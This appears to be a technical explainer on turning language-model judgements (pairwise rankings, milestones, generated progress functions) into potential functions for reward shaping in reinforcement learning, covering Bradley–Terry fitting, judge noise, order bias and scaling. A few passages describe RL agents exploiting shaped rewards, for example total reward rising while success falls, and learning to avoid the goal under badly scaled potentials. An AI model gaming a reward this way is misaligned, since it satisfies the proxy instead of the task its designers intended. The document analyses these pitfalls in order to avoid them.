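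The tests covered web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm, with ten runs per setting. Comparisons were the only source that worked in all four. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but did much worse in NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall.

This is good evidence for using a network trained on comparisons, but weaker evidence that comparisons are a better question format. The network learned from many answers, which averaged out their noise, whereas the agent received each direct score unprocessed. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the averaging, which a designer can also apply to scores. Klissarov and colleagues also used the outputs directly as rewards instead of taking differences between them, so their ranking of the four sources may not hold exactly for potentials.

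Two of their other findings bear more directly on shaping. On a grid with a key, a door and a goal, the learned scores marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. The optimal value is the ideal potential, and in Wordle the scores correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal policy. However, no question format can make up for a model that can't interpret the states correctly. In a robot task that involved sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on the comparisons succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, and a separate test showed that the model assigned low probability to accurate captions of the images. Training the model on about 100 captioned images improved the results substantially.

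### Placing a state on a list of milestones

A list of milestones gives the model fixed points to compare a state with:

> Task: pick up the key, open the locked door and walk to the goal square. Milestones: M0, nothing achieved; M1, the agent holds the key; M2, the door is open; M3, the agent is on the goal square. State: the agent holds the key and the door is locked. Which milestone has the agent reached? Do not count progress that it has not yet made. Answer with one label.

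The model's answer is a position in an ordered list of milestones, and a table turns it into a number, for instance 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for M0, M1 and M2. The gaps between these numbers are still guesses, but the designer can read and correct them in one short table. States that fall between the same two milestones all get the same number. The format fails when the agent takes a different route through the task from the one the list follows, or when the model gives credit for something the agent is only about to do.

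*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests both rankings and milestones on agents that work through text. The agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, such as cleaning a cup and putting it away, and simple school science experiments in ScienceWorld. "World potential model" is the paper's term for any pretrained model that judges, without special training, how much of a task an agent has completed.

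To make the milestones, they gave a language model the task description and one successful expert trajectory, which is a record of every step in a solved episode. The model wrote between 4 and 10 intermediate milestones, plus one for the start and one for completion, and gave each a value between 0 and 1. Each milestone had to describe a state that a reader could verify from the agent's record, without referring to step numbers. In their example with a cup, finding it is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. The list then stayed fixed, and the models that judged new states received it without the expert's trajectory. If a state seems to match several milestones, its potential is the value of the most advanced one. For example, an agent that has opened the door and then dropped the key is still at M2.

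The correct answers came from information that the judging models never saw. In ALFWorld, a planning program computed how many steps an expert would still need, and progress was

P = 1 − (steps remaining) / (steps remaining at the start)

ScienceWorld already awards partial credit for subgoals, so Zhao and colleagues used its score. They discarded tied pairs and, in ALFWorld, pairs that differed by 0.12 or less. They looked up the progress value P at the point where the expert reached each milestone, then labelled each state with the last milestone whose value did not exceed the state's.

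The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The numbers in the names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, and the models with "A3B" in their names use only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

| | Pairs, ALFWorld | Pairs, ScienceWorld | Milestones, ALFWorld | Milestones, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.7 | 97.3 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
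| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 | 96.7 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.3 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.7 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.0 |

On average, the seven models ranked 92.5 per cent of pairs correctly and placed 74.7 per cent of states at the right milestone. All the figures are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 questions per test, so gaps of a few points between models could easily be chance. The two 7B models did too badly on milestones for chance to explain it. MiMo-VL-7B ranked pairs as well as models several times its size but misplaced about four in ten states.

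The two averages don't show that ranking yields a better potential. Choosing among six or more milestones is harder than choosing between two states, and a placement that is off by one counts as completely wrong even if the two milestones have nearly the same value. The pairs were also fairly easy, because near-ties had been removed. The consecutive states that Lin and colleagues used are much harder to tell apart.

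Some of the milestone errors may be errors in the labels. Suppose a task requires a key and a torch in either order, and the expert took the key first, so that M1 is "the agent holds the key". An agent that takes the torch first may have as few steps left as the expert did after taking the key, in which case its state would be labelled M1. A model that reads the text of M1 would correctly answer M0, but this would be counted as an error.

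The main practical drawback of this method is that it uses an expert trajectory, which isn't available for a task nobody has solved yet. The idea doesn't depend on having one, since a designer or a language model can write milestones from the task description alone, but Zhao and colleagues did not test how well such milestones would work. Policies trained with Zhao and colleagues' milestone values succeeded more often than policies trained only on final outcomes.

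### Asking once for a program

Instead of judging states one by one, a language model can write a function that computes progress from the variables of the environment. The prompt describes the variables:

> Write a Python function that returns progress between 0 and 1 for this task: pick up the key, open the locked door and walk to the goal square. The available variables are has_key, door_open, steps_to_key, steps_to_door and steps_to_goal.

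A simple answer would return 0.8 if the door is open, 0.5 if the agent holds the key and 0.2 otherwise. A better one would also use the distances. If the door is 15 steps away when the agent picks up the key, the function could return

0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − steps_to_door / 15)

while the agent carries the key. A step towards the door then has a shaping term of −0.006, waiting −0.025 and a step away −0.044. The agent gets guidance on every step, which no list of four abstract states could provide.

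The function always gives the same number for the same state, so it meets the theorem's requirement without averaging or storage. For the same reason, a wrong formula misleads the agent in the same way in every episode.

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system of this kind called ProgressCounts. GPT-4 Turbo received a description of the environment's variables, a one-sentence summary of the task and a few helper functions for measuring distances. It then wrote a function that returns one progress variable per stage and whether that variable should rise or fall. For turning a two-handled cup, for example, it chose the average distance from the hands to the handles and the angle between the cup and its target position.

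ProgressCounts divides the progress values into bins and rewards the agent for reaching bins it has seldom visited, rather than using the values as a potential. Its success rate averaged 0.59 on 20 simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes and revises whole reward functions, averaged about 0.56 but had to train with 80 candidate functions per task, compared with 4 for ProgressCounts. When Sarukkai and colleagues used the sum of the progress variables directly as a reward (a raw bonus), the average fell to 0.45. The success rate for lifting a kettle to a bucket fell from 0.83 to 0, although these comparison runs were single trials.

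The failures show what to look for in generated code. Without the helper functions, the model added the object's speed to its measure of progress in a throwing task, and success dropped from 0.76 to 0. In the cup task, the model did well when it only had to name the relevant variables, but failed when it also had to set the bins. Its function returned 0 until both hands were within 5 centimetres of the handles and the cup was within 0.1 radians of its target angle. The task allowed an error of 0.785 radians, so the agent got no signal until it had done more than the task required. Plotting the function's output over a recorded episode would have revealed this in a minute. Current models write much better code than these 2024 models, but the check is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort.

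*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRM4RL, which does use the program as a potential. In a single interaction, GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask and a function Φ that combines the progress within each subtask into one number. The agent's reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success. The subtask function and Φ depend only on the current state, so the agent can't keep a leftover bonus when the subtask changes, whereas it can in the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues.

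Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested PRM4RL on simulated robot-arm tasks from two standard benchmarks, with five runs per task. On two of the hardest tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. Some of the benefit comes from a second component, which gives the agent a short description of the current subtask as an extra input. Without this component, the agent learned more slowly but still did better than with Text2Reward, another method in which a language model writes the reward function. When the researchers rewarded the agent with Φ itself, the success rate rose and then fell, even as the total reward kept growing.

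Both systems depend on variables that a program can read. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in their survey that in real settings the relevant variables are usually noisy, incomplete or missing. Klissarov and colleagues found that generated code could match comparisons from a small open model only when the strongest closed model of the time wrote the code and was given expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge.

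### Matching the question to the task

If the environment exposes the relevant variables, a program written by the language model is usually the best option. It takes only one request to the model, it can measure progress within a stage, and the designer can read and test it before training.

Milestones suit tasks with recognisable stages, such as finding the right document, where judging whether a stage is complete requires reading text or interpreting images. They need a fairly capable model. Their values are easy to inspect, and an agent that takes an unexpected route usually still passes some milestones.

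Rankings make the most sense in tasks without such stages, or when the available model is small but ranks pairs well, like MiMo-VL-7B. The designer then has to ask about many pairs, each in both orders, and fit scores to the answers.

Asking the model for direct scores is the quickest way to get a first potential for a few dozen abstract states. These should preferably be expected scores computed from token probabilities. For video, the probability that an open model assigns to "True" is a good alternative. Yes/no labels work best for single facts, such as whether the gripper holds the key, which a program can then count.

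Before choosing a format, the designer can take about ten states from a successful episode, have the model judge them in two formats, and compare the resulting orders with the order in which the agent reached them. If the episode contains detours, the designer needs to correct the agent's order slightly by hand, because later states are not always better.

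## Combining inconsistent answers into one score per state

A language model asked ten times whether the agent is further along with the key (state B) or without it (state A) may pick B nine times and A once. The designer needs a rule that turns such answers into one score per state. The right rule depends on why the answers differ, because averaging removes some kinds of error but not others.

### Why the answers differ

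Much of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, controlled by a setting called the temperature. For each possible next token, the model computes a number called a logit, and the program divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely one.

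Answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

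The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions, so an answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test this increased the server's time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for the serving program SGLang, which produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in its normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove the rounding differences.

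For a short judgement, this noise matters mainly when the model is undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran open models 50 times on the same prompts and found that token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference between their logits. This curve is steepest where the probability is 0.5. If rounding changes x by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. The noise has more effect when the model reasons at length before answering, because one different early token can lead to a different argument.

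Changes to the prompt can affect answers much more than rounding does. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the judging model JEV on pairs of political statements. When JEV received 493 identical requests a second time, it picked the same winner in 98.6 per cent of cases. When the two statements swapped places, the winner changed in about 9 per cent. Testing JEV only by repeating the same prompt would therefore have overstated its reliability.

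Other models are far more sensitive to order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25 per cent of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76 per cent with Llama 3 8B. The direction of the effect also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on text summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, more evenly divided. JEV leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in another, although its verdicts flipped about equally often in both. So it isn't safe to measure the order effect on one task and subtract it on another.

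Asking for scores instead of rankings does not avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a scoring prompt changed the top-ranked candidate for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts.

### Averaging scores and counting votes

The simplest way to combine repeated scores is to average them. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, which is 0.05 for four scores and 0.025 for sixteen.

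When repeated scores are averaged, the first few repeats help most. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked models to score four responses to a question from 1 to 10, and checked whether the best response got the highest score. For GPT-5.4, it did on 71.7 per cent of questions with one score per response and 81.5 per cent with the average of eight. Most of that gain came from the first three scores. The share of questions with ties, which they counted as errors, fell from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent, so much of the improvement probably came from breaking ties. Breaking ties matters for a potential too. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, gained the most from averaging but remained 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 mini.

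If the model's interface provides token probabilities, the expected score computed from them equals the average that repeated queries with the same prompt would approach, so any further queries should use different wordings. If answers are occasionally far off, the median is safer than the mean. For the scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0, the mean is 0.62 and the median is 0.5.

Labels, such as milestones or yes/no answers, call for a majority vote. If the model places a state at M1 three times, at M0 once and at M2 once, the program records M1. For a question with two possible answers, five votes give the right result when at least three of them are right. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

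10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Five votes therefore raise an accuracy of 60 per cent to 68 per cent, and 76 per cent to 91 per cent.

For pairwise rankings, a majority vote discards useful information. It treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, although the close vote suggests that the model judges the two states to be nearly equal. It's better to keep the counts and turn them into scores.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

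The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every state i has a score θᵢ, and that the probability of ranking state i above state j is

P(i above j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), therefore equal the difference between the two scores. Suppose B beats A in 9 of 10 queries, and C, in which the door is open, beats B in 8 of 10. The odds are 9 to 1 for the first result and 4 to 1 for the second, so the log-odds are log 9 = 2.197 and log 4 = 1.386. Only differences between scores matter, so the designer can set A's score to 0. B then gets 2.197, and C gets 2.197 + 1.386 = 3.583.

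Although nobody has compared C with A, these scores also predict that C will win with odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent of the time. If the designer asks for that comparison and C wins only 7 times out of 10, no set of scores can match all three results. The program then finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable (the maximum-likelihood fit), which here are 0 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.73 for C. A mismatch this large is worth investigating, because it may mean that the captions of A and C are hard to compare.

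Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If B beats A in all ten queries, a score gap of 5 gives this result a probability of 0.935 and a gap of 10 gives it 0.9995. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no best value, and the program returns whatever gap it had reached when it stopped. The same happens whenever one state wins or loses all its comparisons. This is more common with good models, since a model that ranks every pair correctly always gives unanimous answers.

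The remedy is regularisation, which adds a mild preference for small gaps between scores. A simple method is to add half a win to each side of every comparison. Ten wins out of ten then become 10.5 against 0.5, with log-odds of 3.045, and three out of three become 3.5 against 0.5, with log-odds of 1.946. A unanimous result therefore gives a larger gap when it rests on more answers. In the original example, this method shrinks the scores slightly, from 0, 2.197 and 3.583 to 0, 1.846 and 3.070. Another method is to subtract a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood during the fit. With either method, when all answers are unanimous, the regularisation determines the spacing between the scores.

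### Asking in both orders

To deal with order effects, the program should show each pair equally often in both orders and count all the votes together. A model that always picks the second state then gives both states the same number of votes. This tie gives no information about which state is further along, but it doesn't mislead the agent.

If the order effect is strong without being total, pooling the votes makes the gap too small. Suppose C leads B by 1 on the log-odds scale, and being shown second adds another 2. C wins 95 per cent of the time when it comes second (log-odds of 3) and 27 per cent when it comes first (log-odds of −1). The average is 61 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. The program can avoid this by including the order effect b in the fit:

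log-odds that the second state wins = θ_second − θ_first + b

Extensions of this kind date back to the 1970s, according to *DIAL* (2026). In *OSCAR* (2026), one of the 18 judging models chose the first response in more than 99 per cent of verdicts on swapped pairs. A fit that ignored order ranked this model 17th for sensitivity to quality, which could simply reflect its preference for the first position. Including the order effect improved predictions on all four datasets. Because the effect can vary between questions, the designer should still ask about every pair in both orders.

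A model with low consistency (the share of repeated queries that return the same answer) can still be useful. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model itself predicts frequent disagreement on close pairs, so a flipped answer is strong evidence of an error only when the pair is far apart. They had six small models rank school texts and student essays, presenting every pair in both orders. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22 per cent of the school-text pairs, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano, yet its fitted ranking agreed with the teachers' almost as well (a correlation of 0.68 versus 0.69). Across all the tests, consistency on far-apart pairs predicted the quality of the ranking much better than overall consistency did.

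For the key-and-door task, this suggests checking A against C first. The model isn't worth using if it often gets that pair wrong. But close pairs matter more for shaping than for ranking essays, because the agent usually moves between neighbouring states.

### Training on rankings from unreliable models

Lin and colleagues tested how well this approach works when the language model makes many mistakes. For each pair of consecutive states, the prompt contains a task description, a worked example and the two states' captions, and ends with the question "Is the transition from State[0] to State[1] a good transition?" The yes or no answer is used as the ranking, so a general tendency to answer yes has the same effect as a preference for one position.

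A small neural network then learns to score states from these rankings. For one pair, let c be the share of answers that favour the first state, and let p = σ(d), where d is the gap between the two scores. Training minimises the loss

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

Taken on its own, this loss is lowest when p = c, so the best gap is log(c/(1 − c)), the same log-odds as in the calculation by hand. When c is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so unanimous answers are a problem here too. With only one query per pair, every pair is unanimous, and the gaps stay finite only because similar pairs get conflicting answers or because training stops.

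Lin and colleagues prove that in the opposite case, as c approaches 0.5, the two scores converge. At c = 0.5, the loss is −½ log(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, the loss reaches its minimum, log 2, when the two scores are equal. They define the agent's reward as the difference between the scores of consecutive states, without γ, so when the model's answers favour neither state, the agent should get a reward close to zero instead of a misleading one.

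The experiments used four language models and three grid tasks, with zero, one and two locked doors. For each model, the table shows the percentage of 1,000 pairs ranked correctly by single answers, then by the trained network.

| | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 98 | 89 → 97 | 90 → 96 |
| Mixtral | 76 → 89 | 65 → 74 | 60 → 66 |
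| Llama 3 8B | 69 → 77 | 54 → 55 | 58 → 66 |

The network was often more accurate than the answers it learned from, probably because it has to give similar states similar scores, so scattered errors partly cancel even without repeated queries. With one locked door, Llama 3 8B's answers were barely better than chance, so the network had almost nothing to learn from.

Lin and colleagues then compared rewarding the agent with the difference between consecutive scores and rewarding it with the score itself (a raw bonus), rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They did five training runs with each method. On the grids, differences usually did better. With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, they led to the fastest learning and the highest final rewards. With rankings from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, the agent didn't learn the tasks with locked doors under either method. Results with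 the raw bonus also depended much more on the size of the penalty subtracted at each step to discourage the agent from exploiting the scores.

On three simulated control tasks, the differences mostly matched the alternatives or did slightly better. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, where the raw bonus did better with rankings from the weaker models, especially Mixtral and Llama 3 8B. The prompt included an instruction to compare the robot's speed in the two states. Lin and colleagues suggest that the weaker models followed this instruction too literally and favored faster movement whether or not the robot stayed upright.

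### How much repetition helped

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of repeated queries by starting from correct rankings for the grid with two locked doors. They flipped a random share of these rankings to create datasets that were 60 to 90 per cent accurate, and repeated this on up to ten copies to simulate one to ten queries per pair. At 60 per cent accuracy, agents trained on a single copy earned nothing, while agents trained on ten copies came close to the best possible return.

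Voting alone can't account for this result. Ten independent votes that are each 60 per cent accurate choose the right state about 73 per cent of the time, if ties count as half. The network probably added the remaining accuracy by pooling answers across similar states. Both effects depend on independent errors, which this test had by construction.

The test with real answers used Mixtral, the most inconsistent of the four models, on two grids and two control tasks. On all four tasks, agents trained on score differences learned faster and reached higher rewards with five queries per pair than with one. The grid with one locked door showed the largest gain. This is better evidence than the simulation because the errors came from a real model. However, both conditions used the same 1,000 to 2,200 pairs, so the five-query agents had five times as many answers to learn from. Asking once about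 five times as many pairs might have worked as well. The test also left out Hopper, where repetition would have been least likely to help.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would make far fewer mistakes on such simple grids. GPT-4 already left little room for improvement, which Lin and colleagues describe as a limitation of their study. The results are most relevant to someone who wants to run a small, cheap model, or whose task is hard enough that even a strong model contradicts itself.

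### Separate scores for each agent in a team

When one agent makes a good move and another makes a bad one, the model can't easily judge whether the team is further along. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the model about each agent separately. The caption calls one agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and the model judges whether ego's action helped the team. In one task, where two agents have to press two switches to open a door, the prompt also tells the model to assume that the teammate will act as well as possible, so that neither agent earns rewards for making up for a lazy partner. Agents with the same role share a scoring network.

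The results for repeated queries, from three runs per setting, resemble those for a single agent. On the switch task, agents reached the best possible return when simulated rankings were 80 per cent accurate and each pair was queried four times. At 70 per cent accuracy, they learned nothing useful with one query per pair but learned some useful policies with four. Agents also reached the best return on this task with real rankings from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, queried twice per pair.

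Other results show mistakes that repetition would not fix. In a task where five pistons push a ball to the left, agents learned more slowly from GPT-4o's rankings than from Llama 3.1 8B's, because GPT-4o had trouble with the physics. In a rescue task, a ranking rule written by people slowed learning slightly. The rule always sent the clearing agent to the rubble that blocked a path, even when it would have been quicker to first remove a piece right next to the agent.

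This method breaks the telescoping sum by giving an agent that stays still a reward of zero, even if its score changes because a teammate moved. Suppose a teammate's mistake lowers a waiting agent's score from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent receives zero for the drop, but it receives 0.3 if it later brings the score back to 0.5. The two changes no longer cancel, so the proof of policy invariance does not apply. Giving the waiting agent a reward of −0.3 for the drop would repair the sum.

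### What a gap between two scores means

The theorem about split answers applies to one pair at a time, with the loss on all other pairs treated as fixed. But the other comparisons involve the same scores, so two states can get different scores, and a nonzero reward between them, even when the answers about them are evenly split. Suppose B and C split their ten queries evenly, while B beats A in 6 of 10 and C beats A in 9 of 10. The maximum-likelihood fit gives A a score of 0, B 0.89 and C 1.33. Ignoring γ, the agent gets a positive reward for moving from B to C. This may well be an improvement, since the comparisons with A are also evidence about B and C.

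A more serious limitation is that the gaps measure how consistently the model answers, which can have little to do with how far apart the states are. In the original example, the gap is 2.197 for picking up the key and 1.386 for opening the door. The model answered more consistently about the key, perhaps because its caption was clearer, so the larger gap doesn't mean that picking it up is more progress.

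The gap between two states' scores depends on the temperature. If the model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. B then beats A in about 99 per cent of queries instead of 90, and the gap grows from 2.197 to 4.394, although the task has not changed. At temperature 0, even a preference of 55 to 45 usually produces a unanimous vote. All comparisons should therefore use the same temperature. Temperature 1 is a sensible choice because the vote shares then reflect the model's own probabilities. If the interface provides those probabilities, the program can get the log-odds directly, with one query for each order.

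When the pairs are consecutive states, the consistency of the model's answers can serve as a rough measure of distance. If the answers are equally consistent for every step of a path, each step changes the score by about the same amount, so the score reflects the number of steps taken. Where the answers are inconsistent, the score barely changes, even if those steps represent a lot of progress. When there are only a few abstract states, it's simpler to keep the model's ordering and correct the spacing by hand.

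### Mistakes that repetition preserves

The earlier calculation, in which five votes raise accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, assumes that the model has a 76 per cent chance of being right on every query. But a model can also average 76 per cent by answering the same 76 per cent of questions correctly every time and the rest wrongly every time. Five votes then leave its accuracy at 76 per cent. Because its answers never vary, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the wrong ones as much weight as the right ones.

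Real models probably lie in between. Suppose a model gets the same 10 per cent of the questions wrong every time and answers each of the others correctly 84 per cent of the time, for about 76 per cent overall again. Five votes raise its accuracy to about 87 per cent, and more votes can never raise it above 90 per cent. The simulated tests left out this kind of error, so they are likely to overstate how much repetition helps a real model.

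A small test can separate the two kinds of error. The designer picks about twenty pairs of states whose correct ranking is obvious and asks about each pair ten times, five with each state first. More queries should help where the votes are split, but where the model is unanimous and wrong, the designer needs to change the question. Varying the wording, the caption template or the model may turn a fixed error into one that differs between queries, which averaging can then reduce. If every variation produces the same mistake, the designer can overrule the answer by hand or rewrite the prompt. For Hopper, the designer would ask whether the robot is moving forward without falling, since more votes on its speed would only reinforce the wrong scores.

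## Setting the scale and the value at the end of an episode

In the key-and-door task, the Bradley–Terry fit gave A (no key) a score of 0, B (key held) 2.197 and C (door open) 3.583. These scores have no natural zero or unit, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Before adding differences between the scores to that reward, the designer has to choose the potential's zero point, how large its values may be, and its value at the end of an episode.

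### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The fit determines only the differences between scores, so setting A to 0 was arbitrary. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) instead makes the scores sum to zero.

The noise in the model's answers sets the unit, so the temperature affects the gaps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry probability as σ(μ/s), where μ is the difference between two items and s measures the noise in judging it.

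If some pairs are harder to judge than others, even the fitted order can be wrong. Suppose C beats B in 55 of 100 answers and beats A in 55 of 100, while B beats A in 73 of 100. C wins both of its comparisons, yet the maximum-likelihood fit ranks B first, with scores of about 0.6 for B, about 0.5 for C and 0 for A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a similar case and proves that if each pair may have its own sensitivity, any scores in the right order can reproduce the answers exactly. The designer should therefore check the fitted order against the majority votes, and may stretch or compress the gaps between scores.

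Moving the zero of the potential changes the reward for individual steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) works through the effect of adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. Each ordinary step then earns c(1 − γ) less, the last step earns c less, and every finished episode loses c in total. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the change may affect how an agent behaves before it has found the goal. When state A has a potential of 0, waiting there earns no shaping reward. If the designer centres the scores, A's potential becomes −1.927, and waiting there earns 0.05 × 1.927 = 0.096 per step.

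Multiplying the potential by a factor multiplies every shaping term by the same factor. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) reports that the same potential led to dramatically different learning when scaled by different factors, even within a reasonable range of 20 to 100. Its remedy, learning with several scales at once, worked at least as well as hand-picked scales.

Theory gives little help in choosing the factor. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used the agent's own current value estimates, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. They proved that learning converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. On 40 Atari games, however, an η of about 2 worked best overall.

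### Rescaling the fitted scores

A simple method is to subtract the mean score from each score, apply the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by 0.9. The mean of the three scores is 1.927.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted score | 0 | 2.197 | 3.583 |
| Centred | −1.927 | 0.270 | 1.656 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.127 | 0.567 | 0.840 |
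| Times 0.9 | 0.114 | 0.510 | 0.756 |

The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward, and Müller and Kudenko use it in their robot system for the same reason. Since the potential of the goal is zero, the agent earns 1 − Φ(C) for the step from C to the goal. This is 0.244 with the sigmoid potential and −2.583 with the raw scores. With the raw scores, the agent receives −0.179 for each step it waits in C. Going to the goal is still optimal, because waiting forever gives a discounted total of −3.583, but after first reaching the goal, the agent learns to avoid it. For a goal reward of 10, the factor would be 9.

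Two other common methods are min–max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to the chosen maximum, and rank-based scaling, which spaces the states evenly. The table shows the agent's reward for each move, including the goal reward of 1.

| | Φ(A), Φ(B), Φ(C) | Pick up the key | Open the door | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0, 2.197, 3.583 | 2.087 | 1.207 | −2.583 |
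| Sigmoid | 0.114, 0.510, 0.756 | 0.371 | 0.208 | 0.244 |
| Min–max | 0, 0.552, 0.900 | 0.524 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| Rank | 0.300, 0.600, 0.900 | 0.270 | 0.255 | 0.100 |

The sigmoid flattens at both ends. Two states with centred scores of 3 and 4 get potentials of 0.857 and 0.884, and moving from the worse state to the better one gives a shaping reward of −0.018. Dividing the centred scores by a constant greater than 1 before applying the sigmoid keeps more of them in the steep middle of the curve.

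A single extreme score can distort min–max scaling, and unanimous answers easily produce one. If a fourth state won all its comparisons and got a score of 20, min–max scaling would squeeze A, B and C into the range from 0 to 0.16. The sigmoid would do even worse if the scores were centred on their mean, but centring them on the median gives 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.

Extreme scores don't distort ranks, but ranking puts the same gap between two nearly equal states as between any other neighbours. With many states, it can also penalise progress. If the potential is proportional to the rank k, the shaping reward for moving from rank k − 1 to rank k is 1 − 0.05k times the spacing between ranks, which is zero at rank 20 and negative above it.

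Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that every continuous potential gives the wrong sign to some small changes. They use potentials that grow exponentially, so the minimum improvement needed for a positive shaping term is the same in all states. If each rank's potential is 10 per cent above the one below, every step up has a positive shaping term at γ = 0.95. However, with 50 ranks and a maximum of 0.9, the lowest potential is 0.008, and the shaping term for each of the first few steps up is less than 0.001.

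Ranks are a sensible default for a handful of abstract states, because the gaps between the fitted scores mostly measure how consistently the model answers. The sigmoid is more useful when there are many states and the designer has checked the fit that produced their scores.

### Constants that change during training

The designer should compute the mean, minimum and maximum once, from a fixed list of states, and keep them fixed. Normalising each batch of experience separately gives the same state different potentials. For example, min–max scaling gives B a potential of 0.9 in a batch of only A and B, but 0 in a batch of only B and C. An agent that enters B under the first scaling and leaves under the second keeps a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, almost as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

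A running mean causes a slower version of the same problem. As the agent visits good states more often, the mean rises and every state's potential falls, so the agent gains slightly more reward on entering a state than it loses on leaving. Updating the potential at planned times is easier to control.

Many training programs also normalise the total reward by dividing it by a running estimate of its spread. Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number wouldn't affect the ranking of policies, but a running estimate changes from step to step. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that can affect the guarantees of shaping. If the potential is much larger than the goal reward, the shaping terms account for most of the spread, and dividing by it makes the goal reward very small.

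### Why terminal states need potential zero

When an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the telescoping sum leaves the final term γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent's actions determine both s_N and N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that this term can change the optimal policy, and removes the term by setting Φ(s_N) to zero.
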